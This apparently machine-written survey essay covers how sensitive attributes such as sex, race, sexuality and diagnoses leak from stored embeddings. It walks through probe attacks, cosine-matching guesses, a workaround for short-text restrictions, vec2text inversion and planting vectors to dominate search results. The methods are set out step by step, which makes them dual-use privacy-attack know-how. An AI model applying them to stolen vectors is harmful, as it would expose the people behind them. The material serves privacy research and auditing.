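# Interpretability tools as attribute-extraction attacks on stored embeddings

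## Stored embeddings and what it means for them to leak

An embedding, also called a vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model called an encoder computes from an input, such as a text, a face, a voice or a medical scan, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Search services, face-recognition systems, hospitals and recommendation systems store many embeddings because comparing two lists of numbers is far quicker than comparing two documents or photographs. Organisations also tend to regard embeddings as safer than the original data, since nobody can recognise a face by looking at several hundred decimals. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, an early systematic study of the question, Song and Raghunathan (2020) argued that this confidence is mistaken because software can extract a good deal of information that people cannot see in the numbers.

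Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, supplies some of the software an attacker could use on leaked embeddings. Its methods look for meaningful directions among vectors, describe them in words and alter them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These tools also work on vectors that the user has no right to examine. How much they add to the danger depends on three easily confused claims: that an attribute such as sex or diagnosis is present in a vector, that an attacker with a stated kind of access can recover it, and that an interpretability tool made the recovery easier than an ordinary classifier would have. An experiment can show that an attribute is present without showing that either of the other claims is true.

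### How an encoder makes a vector

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2026) describes a current open encoder from Google. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each one. Twenty-four layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then adjust each token's list using all the others, so that "bank" beside "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" beside "loan". The encoder averages these lists into one, expands it to 768 numbers with a linear map, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. For images and audio, separate sub-networks first turn image patches or 40-millisecond slices of sound into lists of numbers, which then go through the same pipeline as text tokens. A photograph and its caption can therefore lie close together in one space.

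They lie close together because of training. Each training example pairs a query with something that matches it, say a question with the passage that answers it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Write s⁺ for the similarity of the matching pair and s⁻ for the similarity of the query to each of many passages that do not match. In simplified form the main loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

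loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how severely a near miss counts. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, only when the match outscores every rival. Training therefore turns matching vectors towards each other and drives the rest apart. The rivals include the other examples in the same batch and "hard negatives", passages that resemble a right answer and are wrong. EmbeddingGemma 2 also learned by copying the vectors of a larger Google encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, so some of the distinctions its vectors draw came from another model's vectors.

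### Where vectors are kept

Most text embeddings sit in vector databases. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how these databases handle a query. An encoder turns the query into a vector, an index finds the nearest stored vectors, and the database fetches the records they belong to. These databases hold millions or billions of vectors, and many supply chatbots with records to use in their answers. Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, also hosts ready-made embeddings of financial, medical and shopping data, which users load directly into their own applications.

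Commercial services also store embeddings. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists video recommendation and audio search among the uses of its encoder, which produces 3,072 numbers per input. Recommendation systems can embed people as well as products, and a person's vector is in effect a user profile. Song and Raghunathan mention vectors built from YouTube viewing, film ratings and locations.

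A template is an embedding that a system stores to recognise a person, usually from their face or voice. At enrolment, the system computes the template from a photograph or recording. Later, it checks whether the embedding of a new sample is close enough to the template to count as the same person. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) examined two face encoders, which produce templates of 128 and 512 numbers.

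Hospitals have reasons to share embeddings of scans instead of the scans themselves. He, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the embeddings take less storage and bandwidth, and that a recipient can train a small classifier on them without running the large encoder. Public collections of chest X-ray embeddings already exist. Since a general-purpose encoder serves many medical tasks, a recipient of embeddings shared for one diagnosis also gets much of the information needed for others.

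### Why a vector carries more than its purpose

Face templates are a hard test for attribute extraction because a recognition system should ignore anything about a person that changes from day to day. Terhörst and colleagues trained a neural network to predict 113 attribute labels from two photograph collections, using only the templates. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with the attribute and on people without it) exceeded 90% for 39 of them, and for another 35 when the researchers kept only the most confident half of the predictions. The easiest attributes to predict included age, hairstyle, beard, make-up and glasses, most of which the encoder should have discarded. The researchers had dropped about half of the labels in one collection as unreliable, which probably inflates these figures. They also noted that, although successful prediction shows that a template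 contains an attribute, a failure may only mean that the classifier was too weak or the data too limited.

An embedding can reveal an attribute that is almost unrelated to the one its encoder was trained to detect. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men's faces from women's, using a collection in which sex and race were almost unrelated (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). They then trained a second classifier to guess race from the first network's internal vector. It was right 62% of the time, against 43% for always naming the most common group. The figure stayed between 61% and 62% when they trained the sex classifier on faces of a single race, which gave it no racial differences to learn from. Correlation between sex and race therefore doesn't explain the result. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. Facial features that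 help to identify sex, such as shape and shading, also help to identify other attributes. The attacker in this experiment had a labelled set half the size of the network's own training data, so the result is better evidence of what the vectors contain than of what an ordinary thief could extract from them.

Contrastive training gives a further reason, because an encoder that must pick one passage out of thousands benefits from any property that distinguishes texts, even one unrelated to topic. Song and Raghunathan studied encoders trained to match sentences that occur together, such as consecutive sentences. Neighbouring sentences usually share an author, so style helps with the match. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, these encoders' embeddings identified writers among hundreds of candidates 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods of style analysis and embeddings from other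 kinds of training.

### What an attacker can reach

A particular attacker may be unable to extract an attribute that is present in a vector. The table lists four kinds of access, and an attacker may have one or more of them.

| Access | Who might have it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | Someone who has copied a database | Finding which records resemble one another, without knowing what the resemblance consists of |
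| Vectors and queries to the encoder | A hosting company that knows which encoder its client uses | Embedding labelled public data, training a classifier on it and applying the classifier to the stored vectors |
| Vectors and some known labels | A hospital that receives shared embeddings and holds records for its own patients | Training a classifier on the stored vectors directly, without the encoder |
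| Permission to write to the store | A contributor to a shared database or public dataset | Planting or altering vectors, and so changing what searches return |

Someone who obtains stored vectors can often learn which encoder produced them with little extra work. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) considers a server that carries out searches faithfully but keeps everything it observes. If its operator knows or guesses the encoder, they can identify the topics of clusters of stored vectors by matching them against embeddings of public text. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) narrowed down the encoder behind a search system by sending it odd queries, such as random strings of letters, and noting which documents came back. They ran the same queries through each encoder on a list of candidates and ruled out every one that retrieved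 a different set. The method requires a public document collection and a list that includes the right encoder, but not access to the vectors.

Some attackers don't need the vectors. According to *More Than You Expect!* (2026), someone who sees which records an encrypted search system retrieves together can infer the records' categories, given limited outside knowledge.

Song and Raghunathan distinguish black-box access to the encoder, in which an attacker can submit inputs and collect vectors, from white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open encoder has white-box access. Song and Raghunathan also point out that attribute inference becomes ordinary supervised learning when the attacker has enough labels, and they focus on attackers with only a few dozen labeled examples per class. An interpretability tool would have the most room to help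 when labels are scarce.

An attacker who can write to the store can manipulate its search results, though write access alone doesn't reveal anyone's attributes. Li and colleagues planted vectors near the centres of clusters of stored vectors, where there is almost no real data. The planted vectors made up about 1% of the database but filled roughly 80% of the top-ten search results. In one version of the attack, the attacker doesn't need to read the store, and instead computes the centres from public queries embedded with the same encoder.

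### Attribute inference, inversion and membership inference

Song and Raghunathan also distinguished between the goals an attacker may have. In attribute inference, the attacker guesses a property of the person or text behind a vector, such as sex, authorship or diagnosis. In inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the input or something close to it. Their 2020 inversion experiments recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence. A successful inversion also reveals any attribute that the text states outright, but a vector can reveal an attribute even when it can't be inverted. For example, a face template can reveal a person's age without containing enough information to reconstruct the face.

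Membership inference tests whether a record was in the data that trained the encoder, so it may concern people who have no vector in the store. For faces, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between testing whether training used a particular photograph and testing whether it used any photograph of a particular person. One method relies on overfitting, because an encoder that has fitted its training pictures too closely produces unusually similar vectors for altered copies of one of those pictures. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) applies membership inference to encoders of heart recordings, where access to the embeddings is enough to attempt the attack. If all the recordings came from patients with one condition, knowing that somebody took part would reveal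 their diagnosis. Song and Raghunathan found this form of leakage weaker than the other two in text encoders.

### Measuring an attack with AUROC

Accuracy misleads when an attribute is rare. Of the 19,237 hospital chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 1,423 show a chest tube. A program that always answers "no tube" is right in 92.6% of cases without examining any images. Researchers therefore prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random record with the attribute than to a random record without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

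Suppose an attack gives two patients with tubes the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without tubes 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a patient with a tube and a patient without one, and the attack scores the patient with the tube higher in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75. The program that always answers "no tube" ties on every pair and gets 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, and when an attribute is rare, an attack with a high AUROC can still assign it to many people who do not have it.

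### What the label gives away and what the vector adds

A high AUROC does not by itself show that an embedding leaked anything. In the case He and colleagues examine, a hospital releases X-ray embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often drain the air through a chest tube. Recipients have permission to learn the diagnosis but not the treatment history, which includes the tube. However, anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without the embedding.

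This kind of guessing is called imputation, and it can explain much of the apparent leakage. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared imputation with four published black-box attacks on trained models and found that it beat three and roughly equalled the fourth. The safety of a store depends on the remaining leakage, called conditional leakage, which is what an embedding reveals about an attribute beyond what the authorised use already reveals. For the X-rays, conditional leakage would let someone tell patients with tubes from patients without them when both have the same diagnosis.

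He and colleagues give a formula for the most that the authorised label can achieve alone. Let b be the difference in the label's rate between the two attribute groups, here the share with pneumothorax among patients with tubes minus the share among patients without. The highest AUROC obtainable from the label is

ceiling = 1/2 + |b|/2

Suppose 70% of patients with tubes and 20% of patients without tubes have the diagnosis, and we draw one patient from each group and rank the two by diagnosis. The ranking is right when only the patient with the tube has the diagnosis, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It is wrong when only the other patient has it, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The two tie in the remaining 0.38 of draws, and each tie counts as half, so the total is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. This matches the ceiling from the formula, where b is 0.5.

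The ceiling also applies to any attack on embeddings that carry no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. For predicting the tube, such embeddings are only a noisy copy of the diagnosis, so they cannot rank patients better than the diagnosis itself does. If an attack scores above the ceiling, the embeddings must therefore have conditional leakage. In the hospital data the two rates are 0.88 and 0.11, so the ceiling is 0.886. The attack on the unaltered embeddings scored 0.934 overall and 0.870 among patients with the same diagnosis, where embeddings without conditional leakage would have given 0.5.

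An overall AUROC below the ceiling does not rule out a leak. After He and colleagues applied a standard method for erasing an attribute from vectors, the AUROC of an attack on the vectors alone fell to 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886. An auditor who compared those two numbers would have approved the release, but an attacker still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. This is possible because only about a fifth of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC consist of patients with the same diagnosis. The rest pair a patient who has pneumothorax with one who doesn't, and erasure can disrupt the ranking of those pairs while leaving much of the signal within each diagnosis intact.

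The within-diagnosis figure averages two groups, weighting each by its number of pairs. Slightly more than half the weight falls on patients without pneumothorax, and only 170 of their images show a tube. The 95% interval, 0.744 to 0.797, is still far above chance. But a single average can hide a group in which the attack does much better, so He and colleagues advise reporting each group separately.

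*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a useful encoder must have some conditional leakage if the input never determines the authorised label with complete certainty. Real data often meet this condition, for example when labels depend on somebody's judgement. If the vectors raise the accuracy of predicting the label from 40% to 80%, then for some attributes they also nearly double the chance that an attacker who already knows the label guesses the attribute correctly. The theorem does not identify these attributes, and they may be of no interest to anyone. Finding out whether they include race, age or a chest tube requires measuring each attribute separately for each encoder.

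## Reading a known attribute with a trained classifier

Training a small classifier, called a probe, is the usual way both to test whether vectors reveal race, age or a diagnosis and to attack them. An attacker collects examples whose attribute they already know, embeds them with the encoder that produced the stolen vectors, and trains the probe to predict the attribute from the vector. The probe then labels every vector in the stolen store. The attacker doesn't need to understand what any of the numbers in the vectors represent. An interpretability tool adds to the danger only if it beats this baseline.

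### The attack step by step

Song and Raghunathan set out this procedure in 2020, for an attacker who can submit queries to the encoder.

The commonest classifier is logistic regression. For an attribute that a person either has or lacks, it estimates the probability p that the person has it:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

Here v is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · v multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results. When w · v + b equals 0, the probability is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

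loss = −(1/n) Σ [ a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

over the n labelled examples, where a is 1 for an example with the attribute and 0 for one without. The sum penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which prevents the classifier from memorising its examples when it has fewer of them than weights. A vector of 768 numbers requires only 769 fitted values, so an ordinary laptop is enough. If the attribute has several possible values, such as age groups, the classifier learns a separate set of weights for each value and picks the one with the highest score.

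The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe measures how far each vector lies along it. Logistic regression therefore works only when the groups differ along some straight line. For example, the first two numbers in a vector might have the same sign for people with an attribute and opposite signs for everyone else. No single direction separates these groups, but a small neural network with one hidden layer can learn the rule. Researchers often run both kinds of probe for this reason, and a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that stored embeddings are safe.

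In authorship experiments with 100 to 800 writers at a time, Song and Raghunathan trained a linear classifier on embeddings of a few labelled sentences from each writer and tested it on 250 others. They counted an attempt as successful if the true author was among the classifier's first five guesses, which happens by chance 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% of the time with 800. Their main comparison was with a neural network trained on the labelled sentences themselves, which did worst in every setting. An embedding can therefore be easier to attack than the text behind it when labels are scarce. Although an embedding can't contain anything that is absent from its sentence, the best encoders had already learned from 40 million sentences, while the network had only the attacker's few.

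The attacker in this experiment needs writing samples from every suspect. The probe chooses among known people and cannot name a stranger.

### A variant that needs no labelled examples

An attacker with no labels can sometimes let the encoder do the classifying. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, write down the possible values of an attribute, embed each one as a short text, and choose the value closest to the stolen vector:

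guess = the candidate c with the largest cos(v, E(c))

where E(c) is the embedding of the candidate. To learn the charge in a court report, for instance, an attacker could embed "fraud", "arson" and "burglary" and see which vector points most nearly the same way as the stolen one. Zhu and colleagues report high accuracy on encyclopaedia, news, medical and legal texts, for attributes that included nationality, birthday and criminal charge. Larger encoders generally made the guesses more accurate.

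A company that runs an encoder could try to stop this by refusing to embed texts of one or two words. Zhu and colleagues got around this restriction by reconstructing the text from its vector, then embedding the reconstruction and the candidates with a second encoder. When the second encoder was the same model as the first, the guesses were about as accurate as they would have been with the original text.

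The attacker must still choose an attribute and list its possible values. The method also suits some attributes better than others. A court report is about a charge, so its vector should lie near the name of that charge. The writer's age may affect only the report's style, so there is no reason to expect the vector to lie near the words "a writer aged 60". A trained probe can detect that effect on style if it has enough examples.

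Random guessing among k candidates is right once in k attempts on average, but beating that rate can be too easy. If most of the biographies in a collection describe Americans, always answering "American" will score far higher without using the embeddings at all. A trained probe can beat chance in the same way. Some of the studies below compare their results with chance, and others with the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always naming the largest group.

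### Faces

The 113-attribute test by Terhörst and colleagues mostly covered attributes that anyone can see in a photograph, such as age, beards and glasses. Whether face vectors also reveal sexuality or politics is much more controversial. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) in effect ran the baseline attack on photographs from an American dating website. They computed vectors with a public face-recognition encoder and fitted a logistic regression. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a heterosexual person, the classifier identified the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women (AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71), where chance is 50%. Human judges were right in 61% and 54% of pairs, respectively.

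Kosinski (2021) applied the same method to politics in *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images*, using pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given a liberal and a conservative, the classifier picked out the conservative 72% of the time. It was still right 69% of the time when the two people were of the same age, sex and ethnicity, so those traits explain only a little of the result.

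Critics doubted that the classifiers had detected anything about faces themselves. In *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that gay and heterosexual people present themselves differently in photographs. They pointed to make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle, which changes the apparent shape of the jaw and forehead. In a survey of 8,000 Americans, they found that answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about such habits distinguished the groups nearly as well as the face classifier had.

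Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) later removed most of these habits from the political version of the test. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and controlled grooming, pose and lighting. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, they found a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual political position, which explains less than 5% of the variation. That is roughly equivalent to telling the liberal from the conservative in about 60% of pairs, compared with 69% for the online photographs. The experiments differ too much in size for the gap to isolate the effect of photographic habits, but it suggests that some of the signal comes from the face and a good deal from other features of the picture.

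The dispute matters less to someone who steals templates from a dating site, because the photos behind those templates are full of those habits. It matters a great deal for passport and access-control systems, which photograph everyone the same way. The evidence supports only a weak inference about politics from these standardized photos' templates, and the dating-site results are little evidence that sexuality can be inferred from them.

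### Voice, gaze, typing and gait

Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, tested 11 encoders that recognise people by their behaviour, using nine datasets of voices, eye movements, typing and walking. Their attacker can run the recognition system and has a labelled reference set. They trained four types of classifier on the encoders' vectors, reported the most accurate one, and compared its accuracy for sex with 50%. Most of the datasets contain more people of one sex than the other, so the last column below gives a stricter baseline, calculated from the number of men and women in each dataset.

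| Signal | Dataset | Accuracy for sex | Always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | VoxCeleb1 | 86.1% and 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Gaze | GazeBase | 57.6% and 77.8% | 53.1% |
| Gaze | GazeBaseVR | 61.8% and 65.5% | 53.5% |
| Gaze | VR Privacy | 56.9% and 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Typing | FETA | 61.3% and 61.8% | 55.5% |
| Typing | KeyRecs | 66.7% and 69.1% | 60.6% |
| Typing | IKDD | 66.7% and 67.1% | 53.7% |
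| Gait | NUS-IGD | 50.2% to 70.4% (five encoders) | 56.6% |
| Gait | OU-ISIR | 61.9% to 70.4% (five encoders) | 50.0% |

Voice vectors leak by either standard, but several of the other results shrink or vanish under the stricter one. On NUS-IGD, a set of only 53 people, classifiers trained on embeddings from three of the five gait encoders do no better than always answering "male". The KeyRecs percentages are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a test set of about 42 samples. If so, the best typing probe got only three or four more answers right than always guessing the majority class would have. Reporting the best of four classifiers can also inflate results on such small tests.

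Leakage depends on the encoder as well as the signal. Khan and colleagues compared two gaze encoders, one trained to place recordings of the same person close together and one trained to pick the right person from a fixed list. The first leaked more in all three gaze datasets. An encoder that is worse at recognizing people can also leak more. Of the two voice encoders, WavLM made about five times as many recognition errors as ECAPA-TDNN, yet its vectors revealed sex more reliably.

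Sex was also easy to read in other measurements on speech, and other attributes were harder. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained an encoder without demographic labels on recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. A linear probe could still read sex easily from the encoder's vectors, while age and accent were weaker and mostly needed a nonlinear probe. Olijslager et al. also cite earlier work in which a linear probe identified sex from established speech encoders with more than 99.8% accuracy and estimated age to within about five years on average.

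Four-fifths of the 11,209 speakers in the data were men, so always answering "male" would be right about 80% of the time, and an accuracy of 85% would be little better. The researchers also left out the 39% of speakers in the original collection whose gender was undefined, non-binary or transgender. An attacker's two-way probe would still label each of them male or female, but the researchers did not test how it would classify them.

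Audio embeddings can reveal who is speaking even when the encoder wasn't built to recognise people. Smart speakers and wearable devices use general audio encoders to detect alarms, coughs or breaking glass, and may send the embeddings to a remote server instead of the sound. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2027) tested whether an attacker given one two-second clip from each of five people could identify which of them was speaking in other clips. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.43 with the YAMNet encoder to 0.72 with CLAP, compared with 0.20 for guessing. For identifying the speaker's sex, it ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

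The figures for sex are less impressive than they look, because Chhaglani divided the data by clip, so the same five people could appear in both training and test. A probe could score perfectly by recognising the three men and two women and remembering each person's sex. The speaker test doesn't have this flaw, because its task is to tell known people apart, but five speakers are too few to show how the attack would perform among thousands.

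### Chest radiographs and retinal photographs

Medical images give the clearest evidence that an encoder can preserve attributes people cannot see. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, examined chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from each of two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. They averaged each patient's image vectors, then repeatedly trained linear probes on four-fifths of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROCs, where guessing scores 0.5.

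| Collection | Encoder | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| NIH | BiomedCLIP | 0.94 | 0.72 | not recorded |
| NIH | RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.87 | not recorded |

Clinicians cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, yet the embeddings from all three encoders contained some information about it. This doesn't depend on medical training, since the results for DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, were nearly as good as those for RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its CheXpert results may be somewhat too high, although its results for sex were about as good on the NIH images. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) also used the NIH images and reported an AUROC of 0.99 for sex.

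These are good measurements of what the vectors contain, but the test conditions favour the attacker because the probe trained on thousands of labelled patients from the same collection as its targets. A hospital that receives embeddings of its own patients might have such labels, but a thief would probably have to train on a public collection, and the probe might not work on images from other machines and patients.

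A comparison with guessing also leaves out what an attacker could infer from facts they already have. Sharma's results on retinal photographs include the imputation baseline, a probe that uses only the patient's age and sex. For diabetes, this baseline has an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on vectors from the retinal encoder RETFound has 0.74. The figures are 0.53 and 0.76 for high blood pressure, and 0.63 and 0.83 for glaucoma. Someone who received these vectors for cataract screening could therefore learn more about the patients' other illnesses than their age and sex would reveal.

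Sharma made a stricter comparison on a smaller glaucoma collection by pairing each diseased eye with a healthy one from a person of similar age. Age and sex did not distinguish the diseased eyes from the healthy ones in the 79 pairs (0.44), but probes on the vectors scored between 0.72 and 0.80. This comes close to measuring conditional leakage, with age and sex as the facts already disclosed. Few of the other attribute-inference studies make such a comparison.

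### Demographic leakage and membership inference

Askari and Golnari used the same X-rays to test whether patients whose vectors clearly reveal their age, sex and race are also easier to identify as part of a training set. They trained 200 small diagnostic classifiers on the embeddings, each on a random half of the patients, with every patient in exactly 100 of the training sets. For each patient, they measured how well the classifiers' outputs separated the 100 trained on that patient from the 100 that were not. They then compared this measure of exposure with the demographic probe's confidence in the patient's correct group.

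Askari and Golnari found almost no connection. Across 72 combinations of attribute, encoder, classifier type and random seed on CheXpert, the correlation stayed between −0.035 and 0.035 after adjusting for factors such as the number of images per patient. Because a small correlation might only mean that the study was too small to detect a real one, they also required the whole 95% interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 results met this requirement.

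On the NIH images, 22 of 28 results passed. The six failures were all for age, in neural-network classifiers trained for the full 30 passes through the data. Their correlations ranged from −0.145 to −0.088, meaning that patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed.

Exposure to membership inference depended heavily on how the diagnostic classifier was trained. With RAD-DINO vectors on CheXpert, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a neural network trained for 30 epochs, though the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis. Patients with many findings or unusual ones were easier to detect. Erasing the demographic information that a linear probe can read barely changed the attack's AUROC against the neural network, from 0.907 to 0.913.

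The experiment concerns membership in the diagnostic classifier's training data, and doesn't show whose membership in the encoder's training data is exposed. For the classifier, a hospital cannot estimate the risk of exposing participation by measuring the risk of revealing race, or the reverse. Vectors that reveal race may come from patients whose participation is well hidden, and removing race from the vectors would not hide anyone's participation.

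### Clinical notes

Language models that summarise documents also produce vectors, which an organisation may keep for search or monitoring even when it restricts access to the documents. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, ran hospital discharge notes through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and examined two vectors that a hospital might store. One is the model's internal vector at the last token of its input, just before it begins to write the summary. The other is the average of its internal vectors across all tokens.

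The probes were trained on 20,000 notes, with equal numbers from five recorded race groups, and tested on 2,500 more. A logistic regression identified the right group about 23% of the time from the last-token vector and 32% of the time from the average of the token vectors, where chance is 20%. For recorded gender, on a version of the model fine-tuned to write summaries, accuracy was 76.9% from the last-token vector and 99.7% from the average, where chance is 50%. Clinical notes contain many words such as "he" and "she", and averaging probably preserves them better than the last-token vector, which the model uses to help choose the next word.

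Someone who tested only the last-token vector would wrongly conclude that race was nearly unreadable in a system that stored the average. Auditors therefore have to test the exact vector the organisation stores.

The probe predicts race only modestly well even from the averaged vector, and the notes themselves may not contain much more information about it. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the doctors' own summaries, it was right 33% of the time. They suggest the signal comes from indirect clues such as other illnesses, medication and social history. They balanced the five groups, so guessing at random or always naming the same group would be right 20% of the time in this test. In a real hospital where most patients belong to one group, always naming that group could easily be right more often than the probe.

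### Recommendation profiles

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked the user vectors of federated recommendation systems in *FedAU2*. These systems keep each person's viewing history on their own device and share only updates to a common model. The attacker obtains the vectors and knows the sex and age of 20% of the users, perhaps because those users disclosed them. The attacker then trains a small neural network on those users' vectors and uses it to predict the sex and age of the rest.

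Without any defence, the classifier's balanced accuracy for sex ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across three recommendation methods and three collections of film ratings or music listening, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For three age groups, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The researchers kept equal numbers of men and women, so always predicting the same sex would do no better than chance.

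The lowest results for predicting users' sex came from a collection of about 1,000 users, where knowing the sex of 20% of them gives the attacker at most about 200 training examples. Results were clearly higher on a collection of 6,040 users from the same film site. The larger collection has both more labels for training the classifier and more ratings for learning the vectors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a small pilot may underestimate what an attacker could learn from the full system.

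### Rare attributes and false positives

Most of these experiments concern common attributes such as sex and age. The attributes people most want to hide are often rare, and for a rare attribute even a very accurate probe produces many false positives. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 people whose embeddings are stored have an attribute, and a probe is right for 90% of the people who have it and 90% of those who don't. The probe flags 180 of the 200 people with the attribute and 980 of the 9,800 without it, so about 16% of the people it flags have it.

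The same result follows from the odds. Before the attack, the odds that a given person has the attribute are 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as likely for someone with the attribute as for someone without it (0.9 against 0.1), so it raises the odds to 9 to 49, a probability of 9/58, or about 0.16. A probe trained on equal numbers of people with and without the attribute will instead give a probability of 0.9, unless the attacker corrects for the attribute's lower frequency in the stolen store.

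The store is still not safe. A flagged person is nearly eight times as likely to have the attribute as the average person in the store, and the 980 people wrongly flagged may suffer as much as those correctly flagged. Accuracy is misleading here, as it was for chest tubes, because always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time, while the probe is right 90% of the time.

An attacker who wants a short, reliable list can flag only the highest scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.96. The attacker could raise the threshold until the probe flagged only one in 1,000 people without the attribute and still catch about 30% of those with it. The list would then contain about 70 names, 60 of them correct. This strategy helps much less with a weaker probe. With an AUROC of 0.78, the best figure for race in the X-ray vectors,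 and an equally rare attribute, the list would contain about 14 names, only about five of them correct.

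## Reconstructing or describing what a vector was made from

A probe can only predict an attribute that the attacker thought of in advance. Someone who recovers the text behind a vector can read it and may find a name or a diagnosis they weren't looking for. Song and Raghunathan's experiments in 2020 recovered many of a sentence's words but not their order. GEIA, an attack from 2023, produced coherent sentences. It gives a language model the vector in place of a first word, and the model writes out the sentence in a single pass. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced GEIA's results.

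### The vec2text loop

An attacker who can query the encoder can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built an attack called vec2text around this check. Its goal is

x̂ = the text x with the largest cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen vector and φ(x) is the vector that the encoder gives for x. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text narrows the search with two trained language models:

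1. The first model takes the stolen vector and writes a draft.
2. The attacker sends the draft to the encoder and receives its vector, ê.
3. The attacker subtracts this from the stolen vector, which gives e − ê.
4. The second model takes the draft, both vectors and their difference, and writes a corrected draft.

The attacker then repeats steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times in these experiments. The difference helps because it points from the draft's vector to the target vector, and the second model has learned from many examples how changes in wording move a vector in a given direction. Those examples are cheap to make. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million short documents with OpenAI's encoder at $35 in 2023.

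For 32-token Wikipedia passages (roughly 25 words) embedded with the open encoder GTR-base, none of the attack's first drafts matched the original exactly. After fifty rounds of correction, 41% did. This rose to 92% when the attack kept several drafts in each round and continued from those whose vectors were closest to the target. With an OpenAI encoder of the time, the best version of the attack exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens, though it still recovered most of the words in the longer passages. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction study, confirmed the main findings.

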